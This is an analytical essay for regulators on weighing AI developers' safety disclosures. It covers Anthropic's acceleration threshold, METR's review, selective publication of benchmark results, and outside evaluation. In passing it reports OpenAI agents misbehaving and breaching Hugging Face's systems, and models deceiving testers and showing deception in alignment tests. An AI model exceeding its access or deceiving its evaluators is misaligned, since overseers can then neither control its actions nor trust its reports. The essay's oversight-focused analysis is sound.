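These figures can all be right, because they measure different things. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI cannot speed up the other half. If AI makes coding 45 times as fast, the whole job goes only about 1.96 times as fast (1/(0.5 + 0.5/45)). Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has used such a model to argue that a large increase in code output implies a much smaller gain in research, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. An official should therefore check that two figures cover the same quantity and period before treating a gap between them as a contradiction.

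Statements can also differ in how much certainty they convey. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* notes that Anthropic warned investors that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". Companies have a legal reason to list every conceivable risk in an investor filing, and Anthropic listed 88 over 93 pages, so a general warning deserves little weight, and less than a specific admission about a past event. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down the danger while presenting "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, as the core of the business. If a company told investors that its future depended on AI improving AI and told a safety regulator that the effect was slight, the regulator should ask it to reconcile the two statements.

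Developers may tell customers about changes that they never add to the system card. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI announced on X that it had changed GPT-5.6 Sol after release. Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, who had been testing the model daily for *GardenBench* (2026), suspected that it had got worse within days. An official who read only the card would have had accurate figures for a version that customers no longer used. Officials should read release notes and ask for copies of the developer's filings with other agencies, allowing for laws that define the same risk differently.

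### Anthropic's account of its own acceleration

All three comparisons matter in a dispute over how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the relevant threshold in the company's safety policy. A model would meet it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also meet it if it came to "observe or expect" a doubling of its models' baseline rate of improvement. AI would have to plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend would have to seem likely to accelerate further.

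METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October and read a private version of the August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the report, and Zinner compares the successive versions of the registration statement. Together, these comparisons show how the wording changed.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report, public version | AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
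| August | Risk report, private version | The central estimate was just under two and more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| 26 October | Registration statement | Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred |
| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
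| 5 November | METR's two reports | The public risk report understated the acceleration, and by October the pace was about twice the earlier one |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress |

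In the second amendment, Anthropic added that its determination did not rest "on what we have observed from current models". It also removed an earlier sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

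Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agreed with much of what METR had found. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that AI is speeding up the company's research but thought the size of the effect was hard to measure.

A regulator can infer that the public wording in August conveyed more certainty than Anthropic had. The wording was literally accurate, since the company's central estimate of 1.97 was below 2. But the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and Anthropic recorded that doubt privately but did not share it with public readers. The next time Anthropic reports that it is just below a threshold, an official should read that as "at or near the threshold" until the company supplies the estimate and its range.

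The second amendment does not prove that the August report was wrong. The report described the period up to July, the system card described one model, and the amendment concerned where Anthropic expected its research to go. The timing also does not show that METR's criticism prompted the determination, because Anthropic had already warned on 2 November, before METR published, that it might soon meet the threshold.

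However, "expected, not observed" should not reassure anyone either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes from data on existing models, some of them unreleased, that progress has roughly doubled. Most of METR's team thought that AI now caused most of the increase, about 80% by their subjective estimate. The two positions may differ partly because of their baselines. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a fairly slow stretch for Anthropic. The company's policy also requires a comparison with its fastest sustained progress without significant help from AI, so a doubling on METR's baseline could be less than a doubling on Anthropic's.

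Anthropic has not said publicly which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing evidence that included forecasts for future models, so outsiders cannot check the basis for the determination. McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving rivals a roadmap, but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. A regulator should give the determination considerable weight as a reason to look at Anthropic's safeguards now, but very little as a measure of how fast its models will improve.

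Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Someone who followed only the system cards would have read on 9 November that the newest model had not met the threshold, and could easily have missed the next day's filing.

### Telling a real gap from noise

Two honest measurements of the same model rarely give exactly the same score. Suppose a developer reports that its model passed 86% of 300 tasks, and an outside tester reports 79% on a different 300 tasks of the same kind. By the usual formula, the developer's 95% confidence interval runs from 82.1% to 89.9% and the tester's from 74.4% to 83.6%. The intervals overlap, so many readers would conclude that the scores agree.

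That conclusion is wrong, because the right test is whether the interval around the difference includes zero. The standard error of the difference combines both samples:

√(0.86 × 0.14/300 + 0.79 × 0.21/300) = 0.031

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 6.1 points, so the true difference probably lies between 0.9 and 13.1 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, though the true gap could be small. If each side had used only 100 tasks, the margin would be 10.5 points and the interval would run from −3.5 to 17.5. The observed gap could then be noise, but the data would also be compatible with a true gap of 17 points, so an official shouldn't report that the outsider confirmed the developer's score.

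If both sides used the same 300 tasks, the official should ask for the results task by task. Perhaps the model passed 25 tasks in the developer's run that it failed in the outsider's, and the reverse happened on 4. The overall gap is still seven points, but chance would produce a split at least that lopsided only about once in 10,000 times, so something must differ between the two set-ups.

Models also vary from day to day. GardenBench is a set of about 100 everyday tasks that Cummins-Mburu and colleagues run on leading models once a day. Between 17 and 31 August 2026, scores moved enough to change the rankings, and the top three models often swapped places. An outside tester who ran the set once and found the developer's model in second place instead of first would have found nothing worth pursuing. (The paper itself gives the number of tests as 105 in one place and 102 in another, a slip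 that an official should ask about and then forget.)

### Developers' scores and independent scores

When a gap is too big to be noise, the official should next check whether the settings differed by asking both sides the same questions about version, tools, attempts and grading. If one side reruns the test with the other's settings and the gap closes, the difference in settings explains it.

In the dispute over acceleration, Anthropic and METR both measured growth with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic put recent growth at about 1.7 times the earlier rate in its system card for a Haiku model, while METR put it at about 1.9 because it included newer internal models. A regulator has no reason to mark Anthropic down for the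 difference, since 1.7 is well within METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The regulator should still ask for results on unreleased models because, as Mowshowitz points out, someone with only the public models could explain the data as a single jump.

An older pair of scores is harder to reconcile. In 2023, Google reported 71.8% for a Gemini model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and independent researchers measured 65.22%. Both gave the model five worked examples first, so the number of examples cannot explain the gap. If each ran the full test of about 14,000 questions, the 6.6-point gap is about 12 times the standard error of the difference, which is roughly 0.55 points. They may have tested different versions of the model or extracted its answers differently.

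When two scores for the same model differ, an official should work from the one that is less helpful to the developer's argument until someone finds the cause. This is the lower score if the developer claims its model is accurate enough for medical advice, and the higher score if it claims the model knows too little to be dangerous.

### When matching results share an error

Agreement between measurements is reassuring only if they could have gone wrong in different ways. If a model saw the test questions in training, the developer and any outsider who repeats the test will get the same inflated score. Developers may also choose training examples that closely resemble a benchmark, which has a similar effect.

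Repeating a measurement does little to reduce error that all the measurements share. Suppose that each measurement of a model has its own random error, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that all the measurements share an error with a standard deviation of 10 points. One measurement has a total error of √(10² + 5²), or 11.2 points. The average of two has an error of √(10² + 5²/2), or 10.6 points, and the average of a hundred still has an error of about 10.

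Forecasters also have to judge how much weight to give agreement between imperfect methods. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that expert surveys, prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for when AI will match people at most work. They think this agreement strengthens the evidence, but warn that all the methods have significant limitations.

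METR's confirmation of Anthropic's acceleration is partly independent. METR chose its own methods and drew on interviews and internal records as well as benchmarks. But it acknowledges that AI companies give it model access and usage credits, Anthropic supplied the benchmark scores, and METR did not test the unreleased models itself. Both organisations also relied on the same index. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on its assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A second laboratory using the same index and assumption would probably have reproduced the estimate of 1.9 times, so a regulator would have learned little from the match. Evidence from another kind of source, such as the time a fixed research project takes with and without AI, would be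 a better check.

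## How the developer's interest shapes what is published

Comparing measurements can expose errors in published results, but it can't reveal results that the developer never published. What a developer publishes depends partly on what it stands to gain or lose. This interest can distort the evidence without any fraud. Staff make dozens of defensible choices during testing, and if they settle most of the close ones in the company's favour, the system card can be too flattering overall even if every number in it is accurate.

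Developers want high scores on some tests, such as coding benchmarks that customers read, and low scores on others, such as most tests of whether a model can help with weapons. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, point out that evaluations serve at once as marketing, tools of governance and evidence for or against regulation. Before discounting a result, an official has to work out which score the developer would have preferred.

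Abdu and Jacobs also argue that companies lend their evaluations authority by describing them in the language of technical standards. A standard rests on agreement among experts, often under a recognised body. A test that a developer designs and runs alone may look just as technical, but it doesn't require anyone else's agreement.

### How results drift without fraud

The choice of test can determine which model scores higher. Suppose two models can each solve half of all tasks, though not the same half. A test made up only of tasks that the first solves and the second fails would score them 100% and 0%. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to criticise Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. This selection favours any model that was not among the five. Wohnig and colleagues are promoting a rival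 system, so they gain if existing benchmarks look bad, but readers can check the argument for themselves.

Readers of a published score can't easily see how hard the developer tried to raise it. A team that gets a disappointing score on coding, which helps sell the model, will look for better prompts, allow the model more time or hunt for a bug in its tools. A team that gets a low score on dangerous biology tasks has less reason to keep going, because the result is reassuring. The coding score therefore ends up close to the model's best, while the biology score may be well below what the model can do.

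The developer's interest also affects which errors get fixed. Suppose 20 of a developer's results contain set-up errors, ten that make the company look better and ten that make it look worse. If staff recheck only the results that look bad, they will fix only the second ten. Each correction will be right, but the remaining errors will all favour the company.

The choice of when to stop collecting data also affects the result. Suppose two models are equally good, and a team compares them with a statistical test that, when run once, would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. If the team runs the test after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as it finds a difference, the chance of a false finding rises to about 14%, or about 19% with ten batches. A reader who sees only the final sample can't tell that the team tested more than once.

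The developer's last choices are how to word a result and whether to publish it. Anthropic described a speed-up that it privately estimated at just under two as "not yet by a factor of 2", which was accurate but favored the company. The choice of whether to publish has the largest effect, because a developer can leave out an unwelcome result completely.

### What insiders report

Developers' own staff describe some of these choices. In Reuel and colleagues' ten interviews, one company employee said that developers consider bias to a reasonable extent, but that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies report nothing about it because they don't want to look bad. A developer's interest can also increase testing. Interviewees said that developers test intensively for offensive content because business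 customers fear embarrassment, but this gives no assurance about subjects that customers ignore.

Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting is weakest where bad findings could cause reputational or regulatory trouble, which is consistent with the low scores they gave developers' reports. But the people they interviewed were sometimes generalising about the industry, and were discussing social effects rather than dangerous capabilities.

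David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major launches and helped to draft its Preparedness Framework. He resigned shortly before 3 October 2026, when *The Atlantic* published his essay explaining why. According to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*, he wrote that OpenAI, sprinting between launches, was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He criticised iterative deployment, the company's term for releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. In an interview transcribed in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that this approach worked for chatbots but that systems which act in the world need the redundancy of an airport or a nuclear power station.

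OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It had recent evidence for this. On 28 September, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems reportedly said had done poorly on alignment tests and shown higher levels of deception.

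Robinson's testimony deserves some weight because he knew the process from the inside and gave up his job. He also hired a public relations firm, though he maintains that the decision to speak was his alone. In his published remarks he criticises culture and rigour but does not allege that any report was false. His resignation therefore gives officials no reason to lower a particular score, but they have good reason to ask OpenAI how many days its testers had with the final version of each model and which planned tests they dropped.

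He also told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* that OpenAI kept publishing warnings while it continued to train and deploy the models it was warning about, according to Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026). If he is right, the warnings were honest but changed little. A regulator shouldn't treat a company's frank description of a danger as evidence that the company is dealing with it.

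### Who pays for the test

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, announced in November 2024. The following month OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Readers could easily have assumed that the benchmark was independent of OpenAI.

OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 problems at its core and had access to the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch AI could have told the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor,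 but many of them didn't know. A contractor's post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, adds that some people named as authors on the benchmark's paper were probably also unaware.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to. But access to the answers could still have raised the score if staff used them to choose between versions or prompts. (Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%, but it suggested innocent explanations, including more computing power in OpenAI's run and a different selection of problems.)

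The 50 withheld solutions are a useful but limited safeguard. OpenAI receives those questions but not the answers, so Epoch AI can compare a model's score on them with its score on the other 250. For a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, the two scores would have to differ by about 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so the comparison could expose a large advantage but would often miss one of five points.

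Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open, and promised to disclose industry funding and data access in future. Regulators should ask who paid for any benchmark in a system card, who owns the questions and who has seen the answers. Officials can correct for an arrangement like this if the developer discloses it, but otherwise the outsider's name gives them false confidence in the results. Money and access can also compromise outside evaluators who run the tests themselves.

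### Twenty-seven versions of one model

The best-documented case of selective publication in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Anyone can type a question and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and a statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on about two million of these contests and found that the Arena let a few companies test several unreleased versions in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in the period before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten, and Singh and colleagues saw none from academic laboratories.

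They then tried the method on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from Cohere, without telling the organisers that they were the same model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between them.

The two scores are statistically consistent. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 17-point lead should beat the lower-scoring model only about 52% of the time. But leaderboard readers look at rank, and a company that published only the second score would have moved ahead of four competitors by luck.

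The more versions a developer tests, the more luck tends to inflate the best score. A margin of 21 points implies a standard deviation of about 11, and the best score among 27 identical copies would be, on average, about two standard deviations, or roughly 20 points, too high. Meta's versions weren't identical, so the winner would probably be partly better and partly lucky. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both serious candidates for release, the versions scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them.

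Developers often finish training with several candidates, so they have an ordinary reason to test many versions before choosing one. But publishing the winning score is a problem because that score may be partly due to luck. Testing the chosen version again and publishing the new score would remove most of the luck. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions each company can test at a time.

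*The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on Chatbot Arena. The Arena's organisers disputed several of the paper's findings, and its test of one pair of identical model copies can't show how much a developer usually gains by picking the higher score. Still, a developer who can choose between two noisy scores will tend to pick the higher, whatever one thinks of the Arena's policies.

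### Sponsored drug trials

In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated a review for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. The review compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with other studies. The sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. If half of the other studies reported favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

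The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks of rigour, and they were better at concealing from participants and staff who was receiving which treatment. Their more favourable results therefore probably came from something those checks don't cover, such as comparing a company's drug with too low a dose of a rival's, or leaving a failed trial unpublished. Companies may also put their money into the most promising products, which would explain some of the gap without any bias. Even if sponsorship caused the whole gap, only about one in five favourable sponsored results (0.27/1.27) would be favourable because of it. That justifies discounting sponsored results but not disregarding them.

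An earlier study measured selective publication in drug trials. Manufacturers submit their trials to the FDA, so researchers can compare the agency's files with the journals. Erick Turner and colleagues did this in 2008 for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA had judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, three were published as such, 22 were never published, and 11 were published in a form that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive outcome. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. The published trials made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full record did.

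AI regulators usually see only the results that developers publish, not the full record of tests. Developers rarely register their tests in advance, and nobody outside the company keeps a complete list of what it ran. A developer's interest could therefore influence system cards more than a sponsor's interest influences published drug trials, though no one has measured this.

### Boeing's certification of the 737 MAX

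The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had access to Boeing's files on the 737 MAX but left much of the checking to the company, under a system that authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

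The *Seattle Times* reported that Boeing's safety analysis gave 0.6 degrees as the furthest that MCAS, its flight-control software, could move part of the tail. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests, but some FAA engineers were still working from the old figure. A US House committee found in 2020 that Boeing had not told the FAA about a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, a delay the pilot called catastrophic. In a 2016 internal survey, about four in ten of the responding Boeing employees who were authorised to act for the FAA reported feeling undue pressure.

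Honest bias doesn't fully explain this case, because prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA over what two of its pilots had told the agency, and the company settled in 2021. But the figure didn't require dishonesty to become outdated. It was right when it was written down, then the product changed and the people relying on the figure didn't find out. A system card can become outdated in the same way when a developer modifies a model after release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

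The comparison suggests that regulators should be cautious about relying on developers' own checks, because a system card has fewer protections than the arrangement that failed at Boeing. The FAA could refuse to certify the plane, and the authorised employees owed duties to the agency as well as to Boeing. Most AI regulators have no such power, and the staff who test models answer only to their employer.

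### Correcting for hidden runs

How much to correct for selective publication depends on how many results the developer could have chosen from. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. The developer's test gives a positive result 80% of the time if the model has the capability and 10% of the time if it doesn't.

Imagine 1,000 models like this one, 200 of which have the capability. If the developer announces a single run in advance and publishes the result whatever it is, 40 of the 200 dangerous models will test negative, along with 720 of the 800 harmless ones. Since 40 of these 760 models are dangerous, a negative result should lower the official's estimate from 20% to 40/760, or 5.3%.

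Now suppose the developer runs the test three times in private and publishes a negative result if it gets one. A dangerous model has a 51.2% chance (0.8³) of testing positive all three times, so the developer will have a negative result to publish in the other 48.8% of cases. A harmless model will almost always produce at least one. The official sees the same published sentence as before, "the model tested negative", but the chance that the model is dangerous is now 10.9%. With ten private runs the chance is 18.2%, and the official learns almost nothing from the published result.

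| What the official sees | Dangerous models, out of 200 | Harmless models, out of 800 | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| A negative from one announced run | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |
| A negative, chosen from three runs | 98 | 799 | 10.9% |
| A negative, chosen from ten runs | 179 | 800 | 18.2% |
| Nothing, after one run that the official knows about | 160 | 80 | 66.7% |

For any number of runs *n*, the chance is

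0.2 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) / [0.2 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.1ⁿ)].

An official can put in other figures for the starting estimate, the detection rate and the false alarms.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of one test on one model often aren't. If the test misses a capability because the prompts are poor, it will probably miss it every time. If the errors repeated perfectly, the estimate would stay at 5.3% even with ten hidden runs. Runs that differ in prompts, model version or grading give the developer more varied results to choose from. The correct estimate for this example is therefore between 5.3% and 18.2%.

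Officials also won't usually know how many runs there were, but they can average over the possibilities. An official who thinks a published result is equally likely to be from one announced run or the best of three should arrive at 8.3%.

An honest developer loses most from this uncertainty. Suppose it announces three runs and reports all of them. Three negatives would cut the chance of danger to 0.3%, two negatives and a positive would put it at 9.0%, and one negative and two positives would put it at 78%. If a developer publishes one negative result without saying how many runs it made, the official can't tell which of these cases applies, and the 10.9% estimate is a weighted average of the three. A company with three negative runs could have earned far more trust by publishing the count, with no harm to itself and without giving anyone dangerous information.

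### What silence means

The last row of the table describes a developer that publishes only negative results. If the official knows the test took place and the developer publishes nothing, the result must have been positive. Of the 240 models that would test positive, 160 are dangerous, so silence raises the estimated probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 67%.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued in 1981 that companies will disclose what they can prove about their quality, because observers treat silence as a bad sign. Economists call this unravelling. Suppose five developers have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and each can prove its score or say nothing. If all stayed silent, an observer would assume that each had the average score, 60, so the developers with 80 and 100 would gain by publishing. The average of the remaining three is 40, so the developer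 with 60 publishes too. That leaves an average of 30, so the developer with 40 also publishes. Only the worst developer stays silent, and everyone can work out its score. If this always happened, regulators would hardly need disclosure laws.

Inferring a bad result from a developer's silence often fails in practice, for reasons that apply strongly to AI. The observer has to know that the developer has a result. If there is only an even chance that the developer ran the test, 180 of the 200 dangerous models and 440 of the 800 harmless ones would produce silence, so the estimated chance that a silent developer's model is dangerous would rise only from 20% to 29%. A company that doesn't want to report a result can also decide not to run the test, so that it has no result to withhold.

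The developer may have a good reason to withhold the result whatever it shows. If half of all developers kept every biology result secret for security reasons, silence would again raise the estimate only to 29%, because regulators couldn't tell a company hiding a bad result from one being cautious.

The observer also has to be suspicious enough when information is withheld. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in laboratory experiments published in 2021. One player knew a number and could reveal it truthfully or keep quiet, and the other player had to guess it. Players with low numbers kept quiet more often than the theory predicts, and the other players guessed too high when they saw no number. Regulators with hundreds of pages to read could easily make the same mistake, since a missing test is easy to overlook.

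Finally, silence has to cost something. When almost every developer stopped reporting environmental impact, no single company's silence stood out, and customers kept buying.

An agency can fix part of this with little effort by publishing a list of tests and asking each developer to state whether it ran each one, even if the result stays confidential. A "yes" with no result then has most of the evidential weight of the 67%, and a "no" shows the official where evidence is missing. The agency should also announce how it will interpret a blank, because a developer has no reason to avoid suspicion it doesn't expect.

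### When bad news deserves more weight

If a developer's interest makes its favourable results less reliable, it should make its unfavourable results more reliable. Courts have long used similar reasoning. US federal rules generally exclude second-hand statements, but they make an exception when the person who made the statement is unavailable to testify and the statement was so damaging to them that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true.

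The arithmetic agrees. Suppose the developer with three private runs reports a positive result, having been unable to find a single negative. About 102 of the 200 dangerous models would test positive three times, but fewer than one of the 800 harmless ones, so the chance of danger would be above 99%. After one announced run, a positive result would give only 67%. The more freely a developer selects its results, the less its good news means and the more its bad news does. (If the same fault in the test caused all three positives, the true figure would be closer to 67%.)

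OpenAI's disclosures about its own agents fit this reasoning. *Fortune* reported that by 16 October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. It's hard to see what OpenAI would gain by inventing or exaggerating these, so a regulator can reasonably treat them as established. However, a developer gets less credit for disclosing an incident that others already know about and could reveal themselves. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, could have gone public on its own after OpenAI's agents breached its systems in July. Also, if most cases took three months or more to be published, a recent period with no reported cases is no evidence that the agents have improved.

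GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger example, because nobody outside OpenAI could have known how the model did in internal tests, and the company gave up a product. The cancellation supports OpenAI's statement that it holds models back, but it can't show how bad a result has to be before OpenAI does so.

A developer's admission that its model deceived testers doesn't make the model's biology score more accurate, but it can be evidence of the developer's habits. Take the official who thought a single announced run and the best of three runs equally likely, and so put the chance of danger at 8.3%. If a long record of publishing bad results persuades that official that a single honest run is 90% likely, the estimate falls to 5.9%. That reduction is modest, and a company could try to get it by admitting trivial faults. Officials should give credit only for admissions that affected a release, a contract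 or an investigation.

Claims of dangerous ability need separate treatment, because they can also advertise a model. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The claim made a general release harder to defend, but it also advertised Anthropic to every large company as having the most powerful tool for finding its weak points. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic was right that something important had changed, but the public evidence confirmed only part of its claim.

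An official can sort results by asking what the developer would have lost if the result had gone the other way.

| Published result | What the developer gains from it | How to adjust the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Low score on a test for dangerous capability | An easier release | Reduce it, unless the developer announced the runs in advance |
| High score on a test that customers follow | Sales | Reduce it, and ask how many versions took the test |
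| High score on a hacking test | Publicity and sales, but also calls for restrictions | Accept that the ability has grown, and wait for outsiders to measure how much |
| Misbehaviour that outsiders could not have discovered | Very little | Increase it |
| Misbehaviour that a victim already knew about | Some control over how the story appears | Leave it unchanged, and ask the victim |

How an official should treat the hacking claim depends on the decision. The official should inspect Anthropic's safeguards based on the claim, because a needless inspection does little harm, but should not repeat the developer's figures as fact, particularly to an agency considering buying the product.

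## What outside evaluators add

An outside evaluator can give a regulator evidence that the developer didn't help produce. Epoch AI, for example, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and confirmed only part of Anthropic's claim. Most AI rules don't require outside evaluation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions and found that 90 rely on self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions fall in both groups because they let developers choose.

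Outside evaluations described as "independent" can differ greatly. The evaluator may have had four days or several months to test the model, and the developer may have chosen the evaluator, paid it or kept a veto over its report. Officials therefore need to know what the evaluator did and on what terms.

### Three ways to check a result

An evaluator can repeat the developer's test, run a different one, or review the developer's records.

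| What the evaluator does | Errors it can catch | Errors it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the developer's test | Faulty settings, coding mistakes, unreliable grading, lucky scores | A test that measures the wrong thing, or questions that the model saw in training |
| Runs a different test | Weak elicitation, a narrow choice of tasks, safeguards tuned to familiar attacks | Results that the developer withheld |
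| Reviews the developer's records | Hidden runs, changed thresholds, conclusions that go beyond the evidence | Mistakes that left no trace in the records |

Repeating a test is difficult. In an August 2025 description of its members' use of outside assessors, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, notes that a repeat may need an almost identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. Evaluators therefore usually repeat only results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They also need to build their own set-up. A repeat should expose errors like OpenAI's faulty configuration for Astra's health tests, but an evaluator that borrowed that configuration would have reproduced the error.

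Outside evaluators can run different tests and find problems that the developer didn't look for. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the nonprofit tested OpenAI's model with its own four knowledge tests and three longer practical tasks, and had its scientists question the model by hand. After the limited release, SecureBio also measured the model's biology safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk requests on this test, while the best models refuse more than 90%. Some of its answers may have been harmless, so this doesn't mean that a third of dangerous requests succeed. But an official who had read only about the model's strong scores would want to know the refusal rate.

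Company records can reveal things that no test of the model would. METR could see that Anthropic's public wording on acceleration was firmer than its private estimate only because it had read both versions of the risk report. However, records describe what a company meant to do, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a document review can't find faults that appear only when someone runs the test.

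The Forum also includes a role in which outside experts help a developer write its own tests. This may well improve the tests, but it isn't a check. If a system card mentions that a company "worked with external experts", the official should find out whether those experts judged the result or only helped to produce it.

An outside evaluator's test could change the estimate of the official who put the chance of a dangerous capability at 8.3% after a developer published a negative result. Suppose the evaluator runs its own test once, with errors unrelated to the developer's, and the test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. A second negative result would lower the estimate to 2.0%. If the evaluator had so little time that its test caught only half of dangerous models, the estimate would be 4.8%. If it reused the developer's prompts and so missed whatever the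 developer had missed, the estimate would stay at about 8.3%.

### Four working days

The main standard for outside testing is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its conditions. Evaluators should be able to ask the model any question and ideally examine its internal workings. They should have enough time and computing power to explore and repeat their tests, and should control the scope, the methods and how the results are presented. The standard also includes questions about conflicts of interest.

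OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit that window, but then received only four business days (six calendar days). NPR found these figures in SecureBio's disclosure form under AEF-1, which notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

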